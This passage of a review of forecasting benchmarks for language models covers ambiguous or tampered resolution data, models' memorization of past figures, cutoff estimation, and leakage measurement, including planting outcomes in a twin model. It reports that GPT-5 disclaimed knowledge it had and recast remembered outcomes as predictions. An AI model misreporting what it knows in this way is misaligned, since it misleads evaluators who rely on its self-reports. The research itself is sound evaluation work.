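This gave a monthly rise of 0.25%. The regulations already contained the formula, and The Star's *US govt shutdown may prompt first-ever inflation bond workaround* (2025) described it in October, before anyone knew whether the Treasury would need it. Under the rules that Tipswatch (2025) quotes, the Treasury will keep using its calculated number for payments even if BLS later publishes an actual one. According to its notes, CRSP would switch to a revised number, so two series that now agree could later differ.

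The Treasury was right to set a rule before it needed one, but the rule would be a bad way to grade forecasts. Anyone with the September figures could use it to calculate October's to three decimal places, so a test that used 325.604 as the correct answer would reward models for knowing a bond regulation. Cancelling the question for every forecaster is better.

### One airport, three temperatures

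One US airport station can have three different highs on the same day, even though an instrument measures temperature directly. Brown (2026) shows this with synthetic readings in *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values*, written for people who bet on temperatures through the broker Interactive Brokers.

- The official daily climate report gives 87 °F. Software averages the station's ten-second readings over each minute and then over five minutes, and rounds the highest result to a whole degree.
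- The hourly airport reports give 86 °F. They usually go out about 52 minutes past the hour, and the hottest part of the day fell between two of them.
- The online chart of the National Weather Service gives 88 °F. The station's system converts 87 °F to 30.6 °C and sends it as 31 °C. The receiving system converts this to 87.8 °F and rounds it to 88.

The last error comes from rounding twice in different units. It can't happen at 77, 86 or 95 °F, or at any other value in that sequence, because each converts to a whole number of degrees Celsius and no neighbouring Fahrenheit value rounds to the same Celsius value. The answer to a question such as "will the high exceed 86 °F?" is yes in two of the three sources and no in the other.

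Prediction markets need a single answer because people have money on it. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that in August 2026, trading in climate and weather contracts on the Kalshi exchange was on course for $1.1 billion a year. Kalshi's *Weather Markets* says that each market names its source. Daily highs and lows come from the final National Weather Service climate report, usually published the next morning, while hourly temperatures come from The Weather Company. A tester who takes the highest hourly temperature as the day's high may therefore get a different answer from the exchange's.

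The time zone decides which readings belong to which day. In summer, midnight UTC is 6 p.m. in Denver. Suppose it is still 29 °C at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, a cold front passes overnight, and Wednesday gets no warmer than 19 °C. In a feed that uses UTC days, Wednesday's high is 29 °C because its Wednesday began on Tuesday evening, Denver time. A ten-degree error is easy to spot, but on most days the two highs will be similar, and the mistake can go unnoticed for months.

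Many weather feeds supply model estimates rather than instrument readings. Open-Meteo, a popular free interface, mainly supplies estimates that a weather model calculates for grid cells, often several kilometres across. Meteostat provides records from individual stations but can fill gaps in them with model data. A grid estimate is usually close to a thermometer reading on a flat inland plain, but at a coastal airport, where the cell may be half sea, the two can differ by several degrees on a hot afternoon. If a tester uses a grid estimate for the question and a station reading for the answer, the difference is likely to determine the correct answer to many close questions.

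Weather station archives often attach quality flags, codes that mark a value as checked, doubtful or estimated. A flag may arrive days after the value, so a program that grades forecasts overnight can use a reading that the weather service later rejects. The tester has to decide how long to wait before grading and whether to use values marked doubtful or estimated.

### The sensor at Charles de Gaulle

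In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint about suspected tampering with its station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. The betting site Polymarket was using the station to settle bets on the city's daily high temperature. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature on 15 April reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, then jumped to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. The station had recorded a similar jump of about 4 °C on the evening of 6 April. People bet a total of about $1.4 million on the temperatures for those two days.

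One trader staked $119 on the second jump and made a profit of $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The odds implied that the winning outcome had about a 0.6% chance. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Forum users suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer as the cause, but police had not announced one when the two articles appeared. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport.

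If someone tampers with a weather station's thermometer, any live test that uses that station gets a false reading, even though the person is unlikely to be trying to change a model's place on a leaderboard. A model that gave a 1% chance to the outcome wrongly recorded as correct would get a Brier score of 0.98 instead of 0.0001, where lower is better. On a test with 50 weather questions, that one reading would worsen the model's average by about 0.02, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

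A false reading affects a daily average less than a daily high, but how much less depends on how the weather service calculates the average. If a sensor read 5 °C too high for twelve minutes, an average of readings from the whole day would rise by only about 0.04 °C. Some services instead use the midpoint between the high and the low. Raising the high from 18.8 to 21.9 °C raises that midpoint by about 1.5 °C, which could easily change the answer to a ForecastBench question about whether one day will be warmer than another. Under either method, comparing the reading with one from a nearby station would have caught the error.

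A settlement program can also record the wrong answer when the thermometer is working properly. Autodidacts' *All Polymarket temperature markets have disappeared*, a blog post, collects complaints about Polymarket's temperature bets for 17 May 2026. One trader pointed out that Weather Underground, a weather website, showed a high of 87 °F for Miami, but Polymarket had already settled the 86–87 °F range as wrong. In Mexico City, the wrong range won, and someone who had bought it at one cent per share turned about $50 into about $5,000. According to the blog, the company's only acknowledgement was a post on X that blamed a "misconfiguration" and promised refunds. The evidence is thin, since it consists mostly of social media posts, but the suspected cause is an ordinary mistake in which the program settles a question before the day is over and records the highest temperature so far instead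 of the day's high.

### Rules to publish before the first forecast

Most of these problems are easy to solve if the tester chooses the solution before seeing any forecasts. A tester who chooses afterwards which weather station or GDP figure counts can determine which model wins, even unintentionally. The rules below would suit most tests, though the waiting periods are only suggestions.

| Decision | Suggested rule |
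|---|---|
| Economic figures | Use the first release. To compare two dates, take both values from the version published with the later one. |
| Share prices | Use closing prices adjusted for splits but not dividends, and read both from one download. |
| Closed exchanges | Use the last trading day, and drop the question if both dates lead to the same one. |
| Weather | Name the station, the report, the time zone of the day, the unit and the rounding. Don't replace missing readings with model estimates. |
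| Late values | Wait 30 days, then cancel the question for every forecaster. |
| Suspicious values | Hold the question if a nearby station differs by more than a fixed amount. |
| Later corrections | Accept corrections of errors for 60 days, then leave the score alone. |

A person still has to judge suspicious values, because an unusual reading can be correct. A thunderstorm, for example, can cool one airport and miss another. That person should decide without seeing the models' forecasts, and should publish the reading, the decision and the reason for it. The tester can also publish the scores with and without the disputed questions. If leaving those questions out changes the order of the models, the difference between the models that switched places is too small to rely on.

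## Tests of what models remember about past prices, economic figures and climate

Using old data would avoid the wait for new figures and most disputes over revisions, since the figures for a year like 2015 were settled long ago. But a language model's training data may include those figures. Several groups have measured how much models remember by asking them for past values without giving them web search or other tools.

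### Memory and good guesses

The most direct test is to ask a model for a past value and measure the error. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu did this for economic and financial series in *The Memorization Problem* (2025). According to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), the models often gave almost exactly the published figure for dates before their training cutoff. Neither hiding identifying details nor telling the models to respect a historical date prevented this.

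*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Board, tested models' memory of US economic statistics. According to *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), it found that models returned a mixture of original and revised figures for real GDP growth. A test that accepts only the first release will therefore mark some remembered figures as wrong and understate the model's recall.

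A model can give a nearly correct answer without remembering the exact figure. US unemployment usually moves by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points from one month to the next, so a model that knows the rate was about 4% in a given year can come close for any month of that year. To control for this, FinDendro, the test by Qian and colleagues, has the model choose each number from four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For inflation in June 2023, the options were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the right answer was 3.0%. The test contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering twelve monthly economic series, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

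The right answer to 47% of the numerical questions is the option nearest to the previous month's value. Qian and colleagues exclude these questions when they measure knowledge, which leaves 1,007. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of the months, so for rate decisions the researchers average a model's accuracy on rises, cuts and holds. Always answering "unchanged" then scores only a third. Random guessing would score one quarter on the 1,007 numerical questions and one third on the 333 rate decisions, or about 0.27 overall.

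OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76% of these controlled questions right. In another version of the test, each value appeared twice, once with a statement of knowing it ("know") and once with a statement of guessing ("do not know"). GPT-5 chose a "know" option for only 38% of all 2,226 facts. The published breakdown implies about 45% for the 1,340 controlled facts, still well below the 76% it got right. Of the controlled facts for which it chose a "do not know" option, GPT-5 got 61% right in the plain version of the test. For Intel's closing price at the end of January 2021, it chose the correct value, 55.51, but with "do not know". The mismatch was greatest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed knowledge only 5% of the time.

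Qian and colleagues tried to clean an old dataset by asking each model what it remembered and deleting the matching questions. Of the controlled facts from before GPT-5's measured knowledge cutoff, 46% survived the filter, and GPT-5 still answered 75% of the survivors correctly, compared with 33% on facts from after the cutoff. The filter worked better on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, where accuracy on the surviving facts was close to chance, but it removed 78% of the usable questions.

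A newer model shows the same pattern more strongly. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, 9,000 in all, about Chinese and US financial facts that became public that month. On the questions for January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose one of the four options. When it could also choose "IDK" (I don't know), it did so 96.4% of the time and got 98.4% of the rest right. The results with the "IDK" option alone would suggest that the model knew almost nothing about 2026.

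### Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date

Researchers who backtest language models often state a past date in the prompt and ask the model to answer as of that date. FinDendro includes a version of each question that begins "Assume that today is", followed by the last day of the month before the one in question. Adding this opening to the prediction question cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. In effect, GPT-5 gave the same answers but called them predictions. It was right on 83% of facts from the period it knew, which would look like extraordinary forecasting in a backtest, and on 39% of later facts.

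The date instruction didn't change the claims in the same direction for every model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they rose from 37% to 46%, again with almost no change in accuracy.

A stricter instruction has a larger effect, at least on older models. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models for the share prices of seven large US technology companies a year after a stated date. They first checked which prices each model could recall when asked directly, and counted a prediction of one of those prices as leaked if it was within 3% of the real one. With only the date in the prompt, the leakage rate was 86.56% for GPT-4o and 86.61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt also banned the use of later information, the rates fell to 7.15% and 43.89%.

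As GPT-4o's leakage fell, the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491, on shares that mostly cost less than $400. A few absurd answers could produce such an average, but it suggests that the model often avoided the remembered price by giving a bad number instead of a sensible forecast. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than GPT-4o on both measures, with leakage down from 36.21% to 5.91% and its average distance from the analysts almost unchanged. The 3% rule also misses subtler leaks, since a model that remembers a price of $300 can pass by answering $285.

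Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, test for leaks without needing to know what a model remembers. Their prompt gives the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures, asks for a forecast one year ahead, and tells the model not to use any other knowledge from the past three years. They then send the same prompt with every date moved to around February 2030, except the date in that instruction. If the model follows the instruction and doesn't react to the dates themselves, it has the same information both times, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

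The test covered 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts under each date. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed it for all three variables. The differences between forecasts under the real date and the 2030 date were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. For example, the models mostly treated the November 2008 figures as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts when given the real date, but put more weight on the risk of inflation when the same figures were dated 2030.

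A model can fail this test without using knowledge of events after the forecast date. In their explanations for November 2008, the models often mentioned a recession that was already under way, and Kimi-K2 referred to earlier rate cuts and stress in the financial system. Using this information broke the three-year ban, but a forecaster at the time would have had it too, and an ordinary backtest would allow it. The models also failed a second version of the test, in which the ban starts at the forecast date, though knowledge of the period could again explain part of the difference. The best evidence of a real leak comes from individual answers, such as a forecast dated 15 August 2008 in which Qwen3 based its inflation estimate on a sharp drop in commodity prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

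The date in a prompt can affect a model's answers more than the data that comes with it. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the US economy and asked for eight market hypotheses on each, with a direction for every hypothesis. Jia then compared how often the hypotheses were pessimistic in 11 crisis months and in 36 calm ones. Adding only the date to an undated snapshot widened this gap by 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B, and the effect was significant in all six models from 2026. Jia also tested snapshots labelled with dates 66 months away from the true ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's pessimism followed the false dates, with a gap 49.5 points wider when Jia sorted its answers by those dates than by the true ones. The sizes of these effects are rough because the 11 crisis months come from only three crises. Still, the results show why removing the outcome from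 a prompt isn't enough, since a model can draw a good deal of information from a date like "October 2008" alone.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

If testers knew exactly when a model's memory stopped, they could use any data from after that date. The studies' estimates of the date differ from each other and from the developers' stated cutoffs.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Measured by |
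|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | End of 2023 | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | Jia |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
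| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | Jia |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

The two results for Llama-3.3-70B are two and a half years apart because Gao and colleagues measure how readily the model gives an answer, while Qian and colleagues count how many of its values are correct. Gao and colleagues ask whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, allow "unknown" as an answer, and measure how much probability the model puts on "up" or "down", whether or not the direction is right. The data from Qian and colleagues fit both results, since Llama still claimed knowledge of dates up to early 2023, although its accuracy had dropped to about chance in mid-2021.

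The remaining disagreement is partly because accuracy declines gradually and each group chooses a different point in the decline. Qian and colleagues take the last quarter in which accuracy is above the midpoint between the model's 2015–2020 level and chance. Li and colleagues take the first month in which accuracy has finished falling. For Claude Haiku 5.5, they found a decline from October 2025 to June 2026, so they report June, but a midpoint rule would give roughly February. Jia asks for the outcome of each month 20 times and takes the last month in which the recall rate is above 0.1. The threshold also affects the results. When Qian and colleagues lowered theirs from one half to one third, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six quarters.

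The conflicting dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 may be just noise. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1,000 random resamples of their questions, and the middle 90% of the resulting dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025. Jia's October 2024 is well inside that range. Jia did find that measured cutoffs tended to be earlier than stated. Of seven models with an official date, five were three to eight months early, one matched exactly and one was a month late.

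Dates later than the stated cutoff are more worrying for a tester. The evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol is imprecise, because the resampled dates ranged from March to June 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, 97.4% of the resamples gave June, two months after OpenAI's stated cutoff of 30 April. This may be because OpenAI collected some of the training data as late as August, according to its summary of that data. Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points between the first and last four months of the period that Li and colleagues examined. Harder questions can't explain this drop, because four older Qwen2.5 models, which were released too early to know any of the answers, fell by an average of only 3.9 points on the same questions.

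Qian and colleagues recommend choosing test periods by measuring what a model knows, and point out that Llama's stated cutoff rules out ten quarters in which its accuracy was already near chance. Using those quarters would be risky, because a model whose average accuracy is near chance can still remember a minority of facts perfectly, and those may well be the famous price jumps that dominate the profits in a trading test. Measuring when a model's knowledge ends is more useful for showing that a stated cutoff is too early. A tester can be sure that a model hasn't seen the data only if the data comes from after the model's release.

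Another remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test period. Qian and colleagues tested eleven such models, from three families, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. All scored between 25% and 30%, both before and after their cutoffs. The models may well be free of leaks, but the test can't confirm it, because they are too small to have memorized even the figures from before their cutoffs.

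### Whether remembered outcomes improve forecasts

Showing that a model remembers an outcome doesn't show that the memory affected a particular forecast. Gao and colleagues designed a regression test for whether it did. They first ask the model about a company's share price on a given day, giving it the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date but no news. They measure recall as the sum of the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down". In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its share price rose by as much as 318% the next day. Asked about that day, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

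In a separate prompt, the model reads a news headline and judges whether it is good, bad or neutral for the share price. The test combines the two in one equation:

next-day return = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × recall + *d* × (forecast × recall) + error

If *d* is positive, the forecasts predict returns better for the companies and days that the model recalls more strongly. Gao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a positive *d* means that the forecasts draw on memory. On data from before Llama's cutoff, a forecast one step more favourable was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in recall raised that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. In a second application, which used transcripts of earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending, the corresponding increase was about 12%. On data from after the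 cutoff, *d* was not significantly different from zero in either application.

A positive *d* could have another cause. Models probably recall the days that newspapers covered most heavily, and on those days the headline may have mattered more for the price. A skilled forecaster with no memory of the outcome would then also do better on those days. The result from after the cutoff doesn't show which explanation is right, because recall is close to zero for nearly all days in that period. With so little variation in recall, the regression would have little power to detect an effect under either explanation.

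Recall and accuracy can also go together when the outcome isn't in the training data. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested four models on questions from Polymarket. The models made better forecasts when they more accurately recalled the results of similar past questions. This is only a correlation, but it shows that better forecasts in areas a model remembers well can come from useful background knowledge. Gao and colleagues measure recall of the outcome being forecast, so leakage is a more likely explanation for their results.

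When the recall question included no headline, the difference between the model's probabilities of "up" and "down" still predicted the actual return (*t* = 3.53). All of that predictive power came from the days with high recall. This evidence is harder to explain away, because the model had only the name and the date to reason from and so must have drawn on something from its training.

Li and colleagues found that memory improves some forecasts and not others. They compared four models' forecasts for dates before and after each model's measured training cutoff, and used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, to correct for changes in difficulty. When the models ranked 30 US shares and funds by expected return, their rankings got much worse after the cutoff. The correlation with actual returns fell by 0.331 relative to the older model. For Chinese assets, it fell by only 0.051, a drop that could easily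 be due to chance. Most of the models had just three months of data after the cutoff, and the next section explains why before-and-after comparisons can mislead.

The result was different for company earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 87% of past earnings per share to within five cents or 10%, but only 31% of those published after its cutoff. Yet when it forecast the same earnings from older financial reports, its error didn't grow significantly more than the older model's did. It had apparently made little use of the figures it remembered. Testers can't count on this, but it means they can't infer from a high recall score how much a backtest overstates a model's forecasting ability.

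### July averages and single days

Weather tests have had much less attention. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models for the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. They compared the answers with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. GPT-5 did best, with a typical error (root-mean-square) of 3.49 °C. Most of the other models had errors of 3 to 6 °C.

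At elevations below 500 metres, GPT-5's error was 1.93 °C, but above 2,500 metres it was more than 11 °C, and its answers were far too warm. Part of this may come from the prompt, which gives the nearest town along with the coordinates. In the mountains that town is often in a valley, while ERA5 gives an average for the whole area. Even so, the models' errors were 27% larger on average without place names.

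The models' answers also reflected the warming of the world as a whole, but not how it varied from place to place. For the temperature change between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024, GPT-5 gave an average of 0.96 °C, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5, but its figures for individual places had almost no correlation with the real ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that texts outside the scientific literature rarely discuss temperature trends at a single point.

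A model can estimate a past day's temperature accurately if it has learned the local climate or memorized that day's reading. For example, the average temperature in Abbeville on 12 July 2024 was 17.95 °C. A model will come very close if it has learned that July days there usually average around 18 °C, and the same knowledge will help just as much next July. A model that has memorized daily readings will also do well on unusually hot or cold days, but only in a backtest. An accurate estimate for an ordinary day therefore doesn't show whether the model has memorized the reading or only learned the climate.

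Kuznetsov and colleagues tested models only on long-term climate averages and changes in them, and knew of no earlier systematic study of whether models can recall numerical climate data for particular places. FinDendro, FinCutBench, HindsightBench and ExAnte don't test weather readings, so none of these studies shows whether models remember the weather on single days. FinDendro's method would suit this question. A tester could offer four temperatures that are all plausible for the place and season, and include many days that were far from normal. A model that has learned only the climate should then score no better than chance. The tester would need to score record-breaking days separately, because newspapers print those temperatures and rarely print those of ordinary days.

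## Why scores before and after a training cutoff cannot be compared directly

Testers usually check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does clearly worse on the later questions, they conclude that it memorized some of the earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison cannot measure contamination, because a model that has memorized nothing can show the same drop.

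### Skill, recency and leakage

A backtest score reflects a mix of skill, recency and leakage. Skill is the forecasting ability that the tester wants to measure. Recency is a model's legitimate advantage on questions close to its training cutoff, where its knowledge is freshest. Leakage is information about the outcomes themselves that the model learned in training.

The effects of recency and leakage are hard to tell apart because both depend on the training cutoff. Suppose a model's training data ends in June, and a tester asks about a central bank's interest rate decisions. For the August decision, the training data includes who sits on the committee and what they said in spring. By the following March, two members may have left and inflation may have changed direction, so the model will probably do worse than it did for August, although neither result was in its training data. For the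 May decision, the training data covers the committee well and probably also includes the outcome.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found this kind of ageing on questions made from daily news. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by about 0.06% a month near its March 2023 cutoff and about 0.13% a month at the end of that year. Accuracy still declined when the models received relevant news articles with the questions, which suggests their background knowledge had become outdated.

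Zhang and Stadie write the relationship as

observed loss = honest loss − leakage, or *m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*)

The loss is the Brier score. The variable *g* is the time from the cutoff to the date when the question resolves, and is negative for questions that resolve before the cutoff. The variable *x* stands for the question's difficulty, for example the probability that a prediction market gave. The honest loss *m*₀ is the loss the model would have if it used only legitimate information. It can vary with *g* in any way, for example because of recency. Leakage *L* is never negative and is zero after the cutoff. The tester wants to know the inflation *B*, which is the average of *L* over questions that resolve before the cutoff.

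### What the theorem says

The theorem says that a model's forecasts, the outcomes, the dates and the difficulty of the questions only place the inflation within a range:

0 ≤ *B* ≤ average of (1 − *m*) over the questions before the cutoff

Every value in this range fits the data equally well, and collecting more questions doesn't narrow it.

To prove this, suppose that the honest loss before the cutoff was *m* + *t*(1 − *m*), for any number *t* between 0 and 1. Leakage must then have lowered the loss by *t*(1 − *m*), which is never negative, to the *m* that the tester observed. The possibilities range from no leakage (*t* = 0) to a model that would have been as wrong as possible without it (*t* = 1). Asking more questions gives a more precise estimate of *m* but no information about *t*.

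Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after. Under the theorem, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85, though a tester might report it as 0.05. The upper end is absurd because it requires a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. If the tester also assumes that the honest model would have done no worse than a flat 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.10. This range still includes zero as well as the observed gap of 0.05.

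A model can score the same before and after its cutoff even if it saw some of the answers in training, for instance because the earlier questions were harder. In *Test of Time* (2025), a language model wrote the questions from scientific papers. Scores did not fall after the cutoff, even though some of those papers were demonstrably in the tested model's training data. Questions based on the same papers can produce a drop or no drop, depending on how they are written.

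### False alarms on ForecastBench

To show that the problem occurs in practice, Zhang and Stadie ran the usual before-and-after comparison on questions whose answers the models should not have seen in training. They collected 1,646 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and gave each of five models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They then split each model's questions at the median date, as if that date were the cutoff. They scored each model by subtracting its Brier score from the crowd's, so higher is better and questions that were hard for everyone count less against the model.

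Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who relied on the usual check would have concluded that all four were contaminated. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which could easily be chance. It also had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, March to July 2026, all five gaps were between 0.001 and 0.017, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap apparently depended more on how much time the questions covered than on which model answered them.

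The demonstration holds only if the stated cutoffs are correct. Zhang and Stadie argue that the gaps would not have shrunk together if one of the models had been trained on later data. Their argument is only partly convincing, because limiting the questions to March onwards would also remove any leak from January or February. Direct measurements are better evidence. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5's knowledge of prices and economic figures ended in the quarter that OpenAI states, and Jia found that GPT-5.5's ended earlier than stated. Some of the gap may come from changes in the mix of questions rather than from recency, but neither cause is contamination.

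### How much a partial leak is worth

A model doesn't have to remember the whole answer for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the share of the answer that the model has absorbed, from 0 to 1. The distance between forecast and outcome shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its honest size. The Brier score squares that distance, so an honest score of *b*₀ becomes (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The saving is

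*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.5, the event happens and *w* is 0.5. The forecast rises to 0.75, and the Brier score falls from (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 to (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. The forecast has moved only halfway to the correct answer, but the score has improved by 0.1875, which is 75% of the largest possible improvement. With *w* = 0.3, the improvement would still be 51% of the maximum.

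The saving also depends on how wrong the honest forecast would have been. In all three rows below, the event happens and *w* is 0.5.

| Honest forecast | Honest Brier score | Forecast with the leak | Brier score with the leak | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The same partial memory improves the score 64 times as much in the last row as in the first. A few surprising outcomes can therefore account for most of the inflation, and the percentage of questions that leaked is a poor guide to its size. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports a similar pattern in three backtests. Requiring the models to correct answers that drew on later knowledge lowered their performance by 0.002 on legal cases, 0.080 on basketball players' salaries and 0.102 on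 stock rankings, which were the hardest to predict without that knowledge.

Partial memory of the answer reduces a numerical forecast's squared error by a larger percentage than its absolute error, so tests that use absolute error are less sensitive to such memory. Suppose a model with no memory of a day's weather would forecast 24 °C, and the actual temperature was 30 °C. If partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the true value, to 27 °C, the squared error falls from 36 to 9, or by 75%, while the absolute error falls from 6 to 3 degrees, or by 50%.

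The formula does not account for recall that makes a forecast worse. A model might, for example, confuse September's inflation figure with October's and move its forecast in the wrong direction.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Measuring the inflation requires outside information about how the model would have scored without having seen the outcomes. The cutoff date is one source, because a model's background knowledge should go out of date gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the average loss changes slowly until the cutoff and then jumps by 0.03, the jump is the amount by which leakage lowered the loss on questions from just before that date. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the loss would not have jumped at the cutoff without leakage.

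The method also works only if the cutoff date is correct and the model's knowledge ends fairly abruptly. Jia's measured cutoffs were as much as eight months earlier than the stated ones. A tester who looks for a jump eight months too late compares two periods that both fall after the real cutoff, and finds no jump. A model's knowledge also does not always end abruptly. In Li and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped from 37.0% to 27.2% between January and February 2025, but Claude Haiku 5.5's declined over about eight months.

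Two other things can make the jump too small. Websites keep publishing articles about an event for months, so training data contains relatively little about the last few weeks before a cutoff. Some outcomes are practically settled before they become official. If a model's training data includes an election result with 95% of the votes counted, the model can legitimately answer a question that resolves a week after its cutoff.

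Even a well-measured jump in scores at the cutoff applies only to questions near it. To correct a whole backtest, the tester has to assume how the model's performance would have changed over the earlier years if it had not seen the answers in training. Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, and equally plausible curves for that change gave corrections for one version of GPT-4o that ranged from −0.105 to +0.172.

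### Comparing with a clean control model

The other remedy is to give the same questions to a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes. Whatever change the control shows at the cutoff cannot be leakage, so the tester subtracts it. This is a difference-in-differences estimate:

*B* = (target's change in loss) − (control's change in loss)

If the target's Brier score rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.23, the estimated inflation is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The target's corrected score for the earlier questions is then 0.17. The control can be a worse forecaster overall, because a constant difference cancels out. But the estimate is valid only if both models' scores would have changed by the same amount without knowledge of the outcomes.

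This condition is hard to meet because a clean control normally has an earlier cutoff. Its knowledge may already be so old that a few more months make little difference. The subtraction then removes too little, so the leakage estimate includes the effect of the target's more recent knowledge. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with a deliberately bad control, GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose cutoff was in September 2021. Using it raised the estimated inflation of one model from 0.020 to 0.055. A control that loses more from age than the target does will instead hide real leakage. A tester can partly check for both errors by comparing the two models' trends over a later period in which neither can have seen the outcomes.

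### Leaks planted in twin models

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on leaks they had planted. They took two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and trained both further on about 95 million tokens (pieces of words). The text included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents gave the outcomes, while the other's had the outcomes removed. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

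The advantage of the twin that had read the outcomes grew with the number of documents. With no documents, the difference in Brier score was −0.003, which is consistent with zero. The advantage was about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64.

The results gave mixed support to the formula's prediction that leakage concentrates on hard questions. Zhang and Stadie first sorted the questions into fifths by the clean twin's error. With 64 documents, the inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest, which was still less than the formula predicted. This sorting exaggerates the pattern, because a large error by the clean twin also enlarges the difference between the twins. When they instead sorted the questions into thirds by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the inflation was 0.053 in the most uncertain third and 0.068 in each of the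 others. The other twin had apparently absorbed less of the answer on harder questions. The algebra still holds, but a tester cannot assume that *w* is the same for every question.

The leaked twin's score dropped by 0.052 between the 90 days before the artificial cutoff and the 90 days after it. The clean twin's dropped by 0.012, and a false cutoff 120 days earlier produced no drop. The method had therefore found the leak at the right date. But the leak had actually inflated the score by only 0.024 per question, about half the measured drop. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the leaked twin more inclined to answer "no" to everything. This did little harm on the earlier questions but lowered its score on the later ones, where "yes" was right more often. A drop at a cutoff therefore reflects everything the contamination did to the model, including making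 its later forecasts worse.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether the methods can separate leakage from recency. The clean twin had learned useful background knowledge from its documents, since it scored 0.036 higher than the original model on the same topics. But its scores before and after the artificial cutoff differed by only 0.001, so recency had not created a false sign of leakage for the methods to correct.

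### Results on released models

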